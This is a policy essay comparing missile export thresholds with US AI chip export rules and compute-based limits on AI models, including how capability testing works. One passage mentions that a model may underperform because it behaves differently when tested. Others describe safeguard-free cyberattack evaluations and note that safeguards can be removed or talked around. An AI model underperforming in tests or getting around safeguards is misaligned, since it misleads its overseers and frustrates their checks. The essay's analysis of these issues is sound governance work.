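The smaller missile stays within the schedule with all three payloads. The larger one complies when fitted with a two-tonne warhead, but it could carry 500 kilograms well beyond 800 kilometres. An official who looked only at the fitted warhead would approve it, while one who applied the MTCR's trade-off clause would probably object. The result depends on the assumed design, but it shows that a schedule can permit a missile that would break the limit with a lighter warhead.

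The two governments have not published the full guidelines, so it is unclear how they dealt with this. For a missile with a known warhead, though, an official could look up the permitted range in the schedule without calculating how far the missile would fly with another payload. Checking that nobody could replace the warhead with a lighter one was harder, but this may have mattered little to the United States, which worked closely with the South Korean armed forces and wanted them to be able to strike North Korea.

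The two countries soon gave up the payload limits. The day after North Korea's nuclear test of 3 September 2017, Presidents Donald Trump and Moon Jae-in agreed in principle to remove them, and they confirmed the decision in November. South Korea wanted heavy warheads that could destroy underground bunkers. The 800-kilometre range limit remained.

South Korea now had a range limit with no payload limit. Iraq had the same kind of limit until the Security Council ended its missile restrictions in December 2010, but the effect was almost the opposite. For Iraq, the Council counted the distance a missile could fly with any payload, so leaving out a payload figure made the rule stricter. For South Korea, removing the payload limit allowed much larger missiles, if the 800-kilometre limit was measured with the warhead actually fitted. In 2020 South Korea reportedly tested the Hyunmoo-4, which can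 carry two tonnes 800 kilometres. With the proportions assumed above, such a missile could carry 500 kilograms nearly 1,600 kilometres, almost twice the limit.

Moon and President Joe Biden ended the guidelines on 21 May 2021. South Korea remains in the MTCR, which restricts its exports but not the missiles it builds for itself. In October 2024 it paraded the Hyunmoo-5, which reportedly carries a warhead of about eight tonnes. Some analysts estimate that the missile could fly several thousand kilometres with a much lighter warhead.

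### Iran: from "capable" to "designed to be capable"

In resolution 1929, adopted in June 2010, the Security Council barred Iran from any activity related to ballistic missiles "capable of delivering nuclear weapons". The ban included launches using ballistic missile technology, so it also covered space rockets. The Council did not define "capable" by range or payload, so the experts who monitored the sanctions used the MTCR threshold.

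The experts applied this test in December 2015, after Iran launched its new Emad missile. They estimated that it could carry at least a tonne for at least 1,000 kilometres and concluded that the launch had violated the resolution. Since the Emad was so far above the threshold, they didn't need to know its exact payload. A smaller missile such as Iran's Fateh-110, which carries roughly half a tonne for up to about 300 kilometres, would have raised the same difficulties as the M-11.

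By then the Council had agreed to replace the rule. In July 2015 it adopted resolution 2231, which endorsed the nuclear agreement between Iran and six powers and ended the earlier resolutions in January 2016. The Council only "called upon" Iran to refrain from activity related to missiles "designed to be capable of delivering nuclear weapons", for no more than eight years. Iran had wanted the missile restrictions removed, so the wording was a compromise that each side could interpret in its own way.

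Governments disagreed almost at once over the missile provision in Security Council resolution 2231. In March 2016 Iran launched several ballistic missiles, including versions of the Shahab-3 and the Scud-derived Qiam. Britain, France, Germany and the United States wrote to the UN that these missiles were "inherently capable" of delivering nuclear weapons, the same term that Christopher and Qian had used in 1994. They called the launches inconsistent with the resolution but did not call them a violation, probably because the Council had only requested that Iran comply.

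The Western governments reasoned that the MTCR threshold marks the point at which a missile can carry a basic nuclear weapon a useful distance. Iran's larger missiles far exceed that threshold. Their engineers chose the size of the engine, tanks and payload section, so they designed the missiles to have this capability, even if they intended to use only conventional warheads.

Iran answered that it had no nuclear weapons programme and had designed its missiles only for conventional warheads, so the resolution did not apply to them. Russia agreed, arguing that the MTCR's figures were for controlling exports and that the Council had not mentioned them in resolution 2231. Anyone alleging a breach therefore had to show that Iran had designed a particular missile to carry a nuclear weapon.

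The wording favours the Iranian and Russian reading, because the Council added "designed to be" to a phrase it had used five years earlier. On the Western reading, every capable missile would still count, and the new words would exclude only missiles that need substantial modification to carry a nuclear weapon. That is a small change for a phrase on which the negotiators had to compromise.

The Western governments had a better argument from practice. UNMOVIC notes that in 2006 the Council used the MTCR's annex as its list of missile goods that countries could not supply to Iran. The Council had therefore accepted the regime's technical judgements in dealing with Iran. Russia could reply that this, too, was a control on exports. But Russia's position was somewhat awkward, because as an MTCR member it had agreed to judge missiles by their capability, whatever the buyer's purpose.

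There was evidence of a nuclear design, but it was disputed. In November 2011 the IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, described documents about fitting a new spherical payload into the nose of the Shahab-3. The agency thought the payload was probably nuclear, while Iran called the documents forgeries. Even if genuine, the documents concerned a change to the nose of an existing missile, so they did not show that anyone had designed the whole missile for a nuclear warhead.

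The Council also did not specify whose intentions mattered. The Shahab-3 derives from North Korea's Nodong, and the Qiam from the Soviet Scud, for which the Soviet Union had nuclear warheads. If the original designer's purpose counts, Iran may have inherited a design meant to be nuclear-capable without sharing that purpose.

UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, based on its work in Iraq, had warned that a mandate with loose language "can and probably will be exploited by both sides". In July 2016 the UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, wrote that Iran's launches were not consistent with the constructive spirit of the nuclear agreement, but he left it to the Council to interpret the resolution. The Council never did, and any ruling would have needed Russia's consent. The missile clause expired on 18 October 2023 with the disagreement unresolved.

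### After September 2025

Resolution 2231 also contained a procedure, often called snapback, for restoring the earlier sanctions. If a party to the nuclear agreement notified the Council of serious non-performance, the old resolutions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025. A vote to continue the suspension failed on 19 September, and a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed a week later. The three European governments and the United States hold that resolution 1929 came back into force on the night of 27 September.

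Iran, Russia and China reject this. They argue that the European governments' notice had no legal effect because those governments had broken their own commitments under the agreement and had not properly followed its procedure for settling disputes. On 18 October 2025, the date originally set for resolution 2231 to end, the three countries declared that it had expired.

The argument over "designed to be" has therefore largely given way to one over whether any UN limit exists, which better evidence about a missile's range or payload cannot settle. The Western view is that Iran is again under a binding ban on activity related to missiles "capable of" delivering nuclear weapons, and that many of its existing missiles fall under it. Iran and Russia hold that the Council places no restriction on Iran's missiles.

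If resolution 1929 does apply, foreign governments can judge Iran's larger missiles against it fairly well from a distance, using test flights, photographs and recovered wreckage. Judging a missile under resolution 2231 required evidence of what its designers had intended, which is more likely to be in documents or engineers' memories. Neither resolution required Iran to admit missile inspectors like UNMOVIC's, who could measure a missile in its factory and order its destruction.

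## Did the same thing happen with export limits on AI chips?

The same thing partly happened with AI chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted chip exports to China with a limit based on two quantities. Within about a month Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was offering a chip that met the threshold for one quantity but fell below the threshold for the other. Nvidia had altered its product, whereas China kept the M-11 below the missile limit by quoting its range with a heavy warhead. The American government tightened the rules to cover that chip a year later, and Nvidia then designed another to fit the new limits.

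### Two figures in October 2022

Developers train large AI models on thousands of chips at once. Each chip multiplies and adds numbers very quickly, and the chips constantly exchange their results. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set a figure for each ability. Exporters needed a licence to send China a chip only if it had both:

- a computing performance of at least 4,800, found by multiplying its trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation; and
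- a total data rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second to and from other chips, leaving out ordinary working memory.

Multiplying by the number of bits puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale, since many chips can do about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones. In the rule's example, 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second and 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second both come to 4,800. The bureau's default was to refuse most licence applications. Another entry covered any chip that exceeded either of two much lower thresholds, but it required licences only for destinations such as Iran and North Korea.

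Nvidia's A100, then widely used for training, performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and multiplying 624 by 8 gives 4,992. Its fast links to other chips carry exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Officials probably set the limits with this chip in mind, much as the MTCR's founders may have set theirs with the Scud-B in mind.

Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese customers in November 2022 and followed it with the H800, a version of its newer H100. The table uses Nvidia's published specifications for the versions with the fastest links. The data rates include each chip's connection to the rest of its computer, because the rule counted all inputs and outputs.

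| Chip | Computing performance (limit 4,800) | Data rate in GB/s (limit 600) | Licence needed for China in 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 664 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 464 | No |
| H100 | 15,832 | 1,028 | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 528 | No |

The H800 had more than three times the computing performance set in the rule, but the rule did not cover it because its data rate was too low. Slower links between chips matter most in training, when chips may sit idle until results arrive from other chips. They matter little when a model fits on one chip, and programmers can also arrange the work so that chips exchange less data. The lower data rate was a handicap, but a capable developer could still train a large model on H800s. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 of them to train its V3 model, released in December 2024.

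### Was the A800 a different chip?

The A100 has twelve fast links that each carry 50 gigabytes per second. The A800's total of 400 gigabytes per second corresponds to eight such links. Nvidia could have permanently disabled the other four in the silicon or locked them with software that runs on the chip. The specifications do not show which it did.

This difference mattered under the 2022 rule, which covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the listed data rate. If a buyer could have restored the A800's missing links by changing the software, the chip would have needed a licence all along. Nvidia said at the time that nobody could program the chip to exceed the limit. If so, the A800 was inherently less capable than the A100, even if both began as the same silicon.

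An outsider would have had trouble checking Nvidia's statement. Officials took a chip's figures from the highest value its maker claimed in a manual or brochure. Neither that value nor a measurement of an A800's data rate as sold would show whether the limit on the chip could be removed. An examiner would have to find out how Nvidia disabled the links and then try to restore them.

### Performance and density

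The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) took effect on 17 November 2023, thirteen months after the first rule. It stopped using the data rate to identify restricted chips, so a chip's computing performance could now put it under the strictest controls even if its links were slow. The new rule covered the A800 and the H800. The bureau's stated reason, quoted by Export Compliance Daily, was that chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications.

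The bureau renamed the measure of computing performance "total processing performance", or TPP:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bits per operation

The factor of 2 is there because each step consists of a multiplication and an addition. If a chip can work with numbers of several lengths, the highest result counts. The second measure, performance density, shows how much of this performance the maker has packed into each square millimetre of silicon:

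performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The A800's 624 trillion 8-bit operations are 312 trillion multiply-and-add steps, so its TPP is 2 × 312 × 8, or 4,992. Dividing this by the chip's area of 826 square millimetres gives a density of 6.04. Only silicon made with modern three-dimensional transistors counts towards the area.

A limit on TPP alone would have been easy to avoid, because a maker can divide a large chip into smaller ones. Two halves of an A800 would each have a TPP of 2,496, well below 4,800, but together they could do as much arithmetic as the whole chip. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the bureau added a density limit to counter this. Dividing a chip does not change its density, so each half would still have a density of 6.04.

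The strictest entry covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and also chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their density is 5.92 or more. Both halves of the A800 would therefore remain under control, but quarters would not, because each would have a TPP of only 1,248. A buyer would then need four times as many chips and a way to connect them. A milder entry covers two further groups:

- chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92; and
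- chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

The bureau also excluded some computer gaming chips that exceeded the new thresholds. Whether a chip is for data centres depends partly on how its maker designs and markets it, so the test again relied in part on the seller's description.

### The H20

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was specially designed to meet the American limits, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 2,368, which is 32 points below the minimum for the first group in the milder entry. If it has the same 814-square-millimetre area as the H100, its density is 2.91, which also keeps it out of the second group.

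The H20's large area helped keep its density down. A chip with the same TPP but an area of 740 square millimetres or less would have a density of at least 3.2. Silicon that does little arithmetic still counts towards the area, so it lowers a chip's density much as a heavy casing can lower a missile's official payload.

The H20 has only 15 per cent of the H100's computing performance, but it reads its memory faster, at 4,000 gigabytes per second compared with 3,350. Neither TPP nor density includes memory. Nvidia also kept the H100's full speed of 900 gigabytes per second for links to other chips, since the bureau no longer counted them.

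Fast memory is particularly useful for running a trained model. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training), each stored in one byte. To produce one token (a word or part of a word) for a single user, the chip reads all 70 gigabytes and performs about 140 billion operations. On an H20, the reading takes 17.5 milliseconds and the arithmetic only about half a millisecond. The H20 can therefore produce up to 57 tokens per second, and the H100, whose memory is slower, up to 48.

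This advantage disappears when the chip serves many people at once, because it can read the parameters once and use them for everybody. In this example, arithmetic begins to limit the H20 at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100 at about 295. With enough users, the H100 produces nearly seven times as many tokens. These figures don't include the memory used to track each conversation, and reading a long document also requires much more arithmetic than writing a short reply. The H20 was a good chip for some kinds of work, but it was not better than the H100 for running models in general.

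In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on certain high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that chips like the H20 use. The H20 remained on sale in China until April 2025, when the Trump administration halted exports. Nvidia told investors that the new licence requirement also applied to any chip matching the H20's memory or chip-to-chip data rates. Three months later, the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume sales.

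### The rules in late 2026

Trump later agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which is much more powerful than the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for some exports from the United States to users in China. A chip qualifies only if its TPP is below 21,000, its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and it was on sale in the United States when the bureau published the rule.

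The H200 has the same TPP as the H800 that the bureau restricted in 2023, 15,832, but has faster links and memory. AMD's MI325X, which the rule also gives as an example, has a TPP of about 20,900, within 1 per cent of the limit. The government seems to have set the limit to fit existing products, so their makers had no need to weaken them.

Two conditions make it less attractive to design another chip only for China. A chip must have been available in the United States before it can be exported to China, and a new China-only chip would not meet that requirement. The total TPP of a model's exports to China also cannot exceed half of the total shipped to American customers, so a model with no American sales could not be exported to China.

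The bureau also requires an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States to test a sample from each shipment and confirm its TPP, memory bandwidth, chip-to-chip data rate and memory capacity. Exporters must explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch, confirm that the chips are not for military users, and report which customers in China and several other countries will use them remotely.

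Approval of a licence has not meant that the chips were delivered. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports on licences that the bureau granted for Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026. The records, released by a House of Representatives committee, are labelled "Approved, not shipped". According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), all four Chinese companies the committee highlighted are on a Pentagon list of firms with alleged military backing.

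China, which wants to reduce its dependence on American technology, then limited imports itself. The first H200s arrived under Chinese import licences in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). By November about 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but on 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced without giving a reason that it had stopped shipping them.

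Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad without importing a chip. In May 2026 the bureau confirmed that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies (CM Trade Law, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026). This left open the question of Chinese companies renting computing power from data centres owned by others.

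The bureau addressed them in a rule that took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that listed chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H200s) to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. The bureau adds together data centres that work as one system, so an operator cannot avoid the limit just by spreading chips over several buildings. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

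The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned users. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, judged that these countries posed a higher than normal risk of diversion. The bureau also formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the Trump administration had never enforced.

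### How close is the comparison with missiles?

Under both the MTCR's Category I threshold and the 2022 chip rule, a product had to reach two figures before the strictest controls applied. A seller could therefore offer something very strong in one respect as long as it was weak enough in the other. The three products got below their limits in different ways, however:

| | M-11 | A800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
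| Strong in | Payload | Computing performance | Memory and links |
| Below the limit in | Stated range | Data rate of its links | Computing performance and density |
| What the seller did | Stated the range with a heavy warhead | Reduced the data rate | Reduced the computing performance |
| How a buyer could compensate | Fit a lighter warhead | Exchange less data between chips | Use more chips |

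A missile's owner can trade payload for range, but a chip can reach its maximum computing performance and its maximum data rate at the same time. Slowing the A800's links did not make its arithmetic faster, and a buyer could not recover the lost data rate by doing less arithmetic. The American argument that the M-11 was "inherently capable" of more than its brochure showed would apply to the A800 only if someone could remove the speed limit on its links. A closer parallel is the PGM-4, a British cruise missile whose maker reduced its range to obtain export approval.

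With chips, engineers can make the trade-off when they design a chip or when they combine many chips into a system. Nvidia's H20 combines modest processing power with fast memory, and a customer can make up for weak chips by buying more of them. A limit on individual chips therefore has little effect if a buyer can collect enough chips that fall just below it. Missiles cannot be combined in this way, because two missiles that can each carry 250 kilograms for 300 kilometres cannot together deliver a single 500-kilogram bomb. The MTCR therefore does not need anything like performance density or a limit on a data centre's total TPP.

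Chips are also easier to measure than missiles. Testing a missile's maximum range requires a flight that few outsiders will see, but a laboratory or a customer can test a chip repeatedly. Chip makers also have a commercial reason to advertise high performance, and the 2022 rule used the highest performance they claimed. This helps explain why the argument over the A800 was mostly about whether the limit covered the right things, while the argument over the M-11 was about what the missile could do.

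The United States could correct its chip rule quickly because it acted alone, whereas the MTCR's members took fifteen years to agree on what range and payload meant. Acting alone also let Washington loosen the rule quickly. Its limits bind foreign chip makers only if they use American technology or their governments adopt similar controls.

The MTCR based its payload figure on the weight of a crude nuclear warhead, but officials have set chip limits by reference to the chips available at the time. The 21,000 TPP limit for case-by-case review is more than four times the figure that triggered a presumption of refusal in 2022. Nvidia had to slow the A100's links to sell it to China without a licence, but it could apply for a licence to sell the H200 there unchanged.

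## Can AI models be limited by what they are capable of?

Lawmakers can write such a limit, but nobody can yet calculate an AI model's capabilities the way an engineer calculates a missile's range. Most AI rules therefore start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can count these operations fairly easily, but the total is only a rough guide to ability. A developer can make up for a smaller training run by letting the model work longer on each answer, training it further, giving it tools, or teaching it with a stronger model's answers.

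### What the compute thresholds count

The EU's AI Act uses capability as the legal test and training compute as evidence of it. A general-purpose model faces the strictest duties if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has them. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers must evaluate these models, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. A provider can contest the classification, and the Commission can also apply it to a model trained with less compute.

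The EU total covers the main training run, fine-tuning before release and generating synthetic training data. It leaves out inference compute, the operations a trained model performs when it answers or acts.

A developer can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their working speed and running time, or by counting about six operations per parameter for each token of training text. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training it therefore took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion operations, or 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is a third of the EU figure.

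California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes operations used in any fine-tuning or other major modification the developer makes to an earlier model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A US Senate bill uses the same figure to define advanced AI. According to the bill-tracking site Congress Docket, the bill would also let the energy secretary propose a different definition for Congress to approve.

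Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, chose much lower limits for a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes banning training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10²³. Governments would also monitor smaller runs and any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s.

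| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Effect of exceeding it | Does DeepSeek-V3 exceed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumption of high-impact capabilities | No |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Duties to publish and report | No |
| MIRI draft treaty | 10²⁴, or 10²³ for further training | Prohibition | Yes |

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends training compute as a first filter. Models trained with more compute are generally more capable, and a developer can estimate the amount before training starts. Large training runs are expensive, so a high threshold also spares most small companies and universities. Heim and Koessler would use compute to pick out models that deserve a closer look and then rely on tests and other evidence, because they don't think compute alone should determine which precautions a developer takes.

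The European Commission takes a similar view, calling training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It uses a lower figure, 10²³ operations, to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose at all. Its *General FAQ* explains that developers typically use about this much compute to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. But a model's abilities take precedence over this figure. In one of the Commission's examples, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations isn't general-purpose because it can only transcribe speech. A model trained with fewer than 10²³ operations can still count if it competently performs a wide range of tasks.

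Governments also have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one, just as missile officials have to decide whether a Scud with longer tanks counts as a new missile. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that, in the EU, a company that modifies another's model may take on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't know or estimate that amount, and the original is in the strictest class, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations. The Commission expects few current modifications to be that large, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

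### Substitutes for training compute

A much smaller modification can greatly change a model's abilities. To make its R1 model, released in January 2025, DeepSeek trained V3 further so that it would reason at length before answering. By the company's own figures, this added about 147,000 chip-hours to the roughly 2.8 million used for V3, an increase of about 5 per cent. On a 2024 mathematics competition for American school students, V3 scored 39 per cent and R1 scored 80 per cent. Part of the improvement came from inference compute, because R1 writes much longer answers. Another company modifying V3 in this way would have stayed far below the EU's one-third limit.

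Distillation, in which developers train one model on another's answers, can be cheaper still. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba on about 800,000 examples, most of them written with R1's help. The fine-tuned model scored 73 per cent on the same competition. When DeepSeek instead trained Alibaba's model directly with reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method it had used for R1, the model scored only 47 per cent.

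If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the smaller model went through them twice, the fine-tuning took about 1.6 × 10²¹ operations, or one two-thousandth of the 3.5 × 10²⁴ that Alibaba had used to train the model. A single H100 could do this in about 1,100 hours, and renting it for that long would cost a few thousand dollars. Adding the operations R1 used to write the examples would barely change the total. The developer benefits from the compute that went into training R1, but that compute isn't counted in the new model's total.

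New York's legislature tried to deal with this in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost of the distillation exceeded $5 million. A developer could have spent a thousand times as much as in the DeepSeek example and still been exempt.

Tools and better instructions can also improve a model without another large training run. In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues measured such gains by the increase in training compute that would have had the same effect. For most of the techniques they studied, that increase was more than fivefold, and for some it was more than twentyfold. The gains were measured on particular tests, so they don't necessarily add together or carry over to other tasks.

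In *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023), Villalobos and Atkinson of the research group Epoch AI found that developers could typically cut training compute about tenfold by increasing inference compute somewhat more than tenfold. They could cut it further on tasks where a computer could check many attempted answers with little compute. This estimate predates models trained to reason at length, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

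The philosopher Toby Ord analysed OpenAI's o1, one of the first such models, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). On OpenAI's charts, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised o1's score in the mathematics competition from about 20 to 80 per cent. Ord estimated that achieving the same gain through reinforcement learning would take about 10,000 times as much of it. This estimate applies only to reinforcement learning, which was then a small part of total training.

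In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was more capable. Epoch AI attributed this to OpenAI putting more effort into the later stages of training. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated cyberattacks. The model's performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, the most the institute allowed. Neither result gives a general exchange rate, and the true rate probably varies considerably between tasks. More time helps with a proof that the model can check as it goes, but much less with a fact the model never learned.

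### What the exchange costs

Suppose a developer trains a model of 400 billion parameters with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the EU threshold. A rival stays below the threshold by using 3 × 10²⁴. Suppose the rival's model can match the larger one if it uses ten times as much compute on each answer, roughly the trade-off Epoch AI estimated in 2023.

Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. A 2,000-token answer from the larger model therefore takes 2 × 400 billion × 2,000, or 1.6 × 10¹⁵ operations, and an equally good answer from the rival's model takes 1.6 × 10¹⁶. The rival saved 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations in training but uses 1.44 × 10¹⁶ more for each answer, so the extra operations cancel the saving after about 1.9 billion answers.

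A company with hundreds of millions of users would give that many answers fairly quickly and might prefer to train the larger model. Someone who needs only a thousand very good answers, perhaps to plan a cyberattack, would use less than a millionth of the compute saved in training. A training threshold is therefore better at identifying companies that will serve a mass market than at preventing a few uses of a powerful ability.

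In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord argues that thresholds based on training compute will become less useful if developers rely more on inference. He distinguishes between inference for customers and inference during training. The first makes every use more expensive, while the second can produce long, careful answers that are used to train the next model. The EU's compute total includes inference during training when it produces training data, but excludes inference for customers.

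A fixed compute threshold also becomes less meaningful as training methods improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that rate had continued after the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, an ability that took 10²⁵ operations to train then would have taken about 9 × 10²³ by December 2026. The MTCR's payload figure likewise becomes less meaningful as warheads get lighter.

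Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, concludes that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed compute threshold to work. She points out that the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 outperformed the older Falcon model, which has 180 billion parameters. Assuming six operations per parameter per training token, Llama took about 7 × 10²³ operations to train and Falcon about 3.8 × 10²⁴, so the better model used about a fifth as much compute. She prefers thresholds that change as the field does, combined with other measures of risk.

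Her examples show that a model can't be assumed safe merely because it falls below a threshold. This is less of a problem for a filter like the EU's, because the Commission can designate a model that the filter misses. It is a bigger problem for the MIRI draft, which uses compute as the limit itself. The draft seems to allow for this, since besides monitoring chips it would restrict research into more efficient training and let a technical body revise the figures.

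### Which version of a model should a limit count?

In November 2026 Anthropic released Fable and Mythos, two products that its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as "the same underlying model". Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

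The safeguards resemble a missile's declared configuration, the settings and use that a seller states. Under a compute threshold, Fable and Mythos fall in the same class because they come from the same training. A limit on what the public can obtain from a model might allow Fable and forbid Mythos. A government that read "capable" as the MTCR does, to include uses that nobody has configured an item for, would put both in the stricter class.

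The US government has already dealt with such a pair of models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic suspended access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5's safeguards did not prevent its suspension, even though Anthropic had presented it as a model it had "made safe for general use". Access returned in July.

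AISI tests models in a less restricted form than most customers receive. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, attacked a simulated company network and both succeeded in every completed run. The institute notes that the results don't reflect how the models perform with their safeguards on. The network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so the test doesn't establish what they could do against an alert security team.

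For a limit on building or possessing a model, the right test is one without safeguards, because the developer can switch them off, and so could a thief who copied the model's parameters. For a limit on public access, testing the product customers use makes more sense, as long as the developer keeps the parameters on its own computers. A user who reaches Fable over the internet can't remove its safeguards directly, though a cleverly worded request might get around them. Testers would need to try such requests before giving the developer credit for the safeguards.

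That credit makes little sense once a developer publishes the parameters. AISI points out in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that users can then remove the safeguards and run copies on unmonitored private systems. The developer can't recall these copies if it later discovers a dangerous ability. For such a model, a limit should count what a competent user could get it to do with some further training.

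How much further training to allow for is a harder question. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, addresses it in words. According to the sponsors' summary, the bill would prohibit any system that exhibits superintelligent capabilities "or can easily be modified to exhibit" them. President Reagan's missile directive of 1982 similarly covered vehicles that a buyer "could reasonably" modify.

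The summary doesn't define "easy". The EU's one-third rule would be a poor guide, since DeepSeek doubled V3's mathematics score with about 5 per cent more training. Cost might be a better measure, but it falls over time. A modification that takes an expert team several months can become easy for everyone once somebody publishes the method.

### Why ability is harder to establish than range

People looking for precedents for AI agreements don't seem to choose the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) often. Wasil and colleagues' *Governing Dual-Use Technologies* (2024) drew lessons from arrangements covering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and from the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates exports of conventional arms and dual-use goods. Vermeer's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), for the RAND Corporation, examined nuclear technology, the internet,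 encryption and genetic engineering. Neither used the MTCR as a main case.

The MTCR offers a developed method for classifying systems by capability, but it depends on physics that has no equivalent for AI. An engineer who knows a missile's masses, propellant and exhaust speed can estimate how far it will fly with a payload it has never carried. In 2003, UN experts used such data to judge that Iraq's Al-Samoud 2 exceeded its range limit. AI researchers can predict fairly well how additional training compute will reduce a model's average error in predicting text, but they can't reliably infer from this whether the model will be able to break into a particular kind of network.

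To find out what an AI model can do, testers must give it tasks and see how it performs. A success shows that the model has the ability, at least under the test conditions, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because it might have succeeded with better instructions, another tool or more attempts. A model may also do worse because it behaves differently when tested.

Under the MTCR, officials calculate a missile's range assuming full tanks, so every missile has a definite maximum range. An AI model has no equivalent of a full tank, because its user can keep paying for more inference compute. AISI had not found a point at which more compute stopped improving Mythos Preview's performance. A legal test would therefore have to set a budget, such as 100 million tokens or $1,000 per task. A developer could then sell a model that failed at that budget but succeeded at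 twice the budget, just as a seller can offer a missile with a range of 290 kilometres to stay below the MTCR's 300-kilometre threshold.

Test results also go out of date quickly. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI then built harder networks with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but by December GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it without human help. A legal limit based on The Last Ones in the spring would no longer have distinguished the strongest models by the end of the year.

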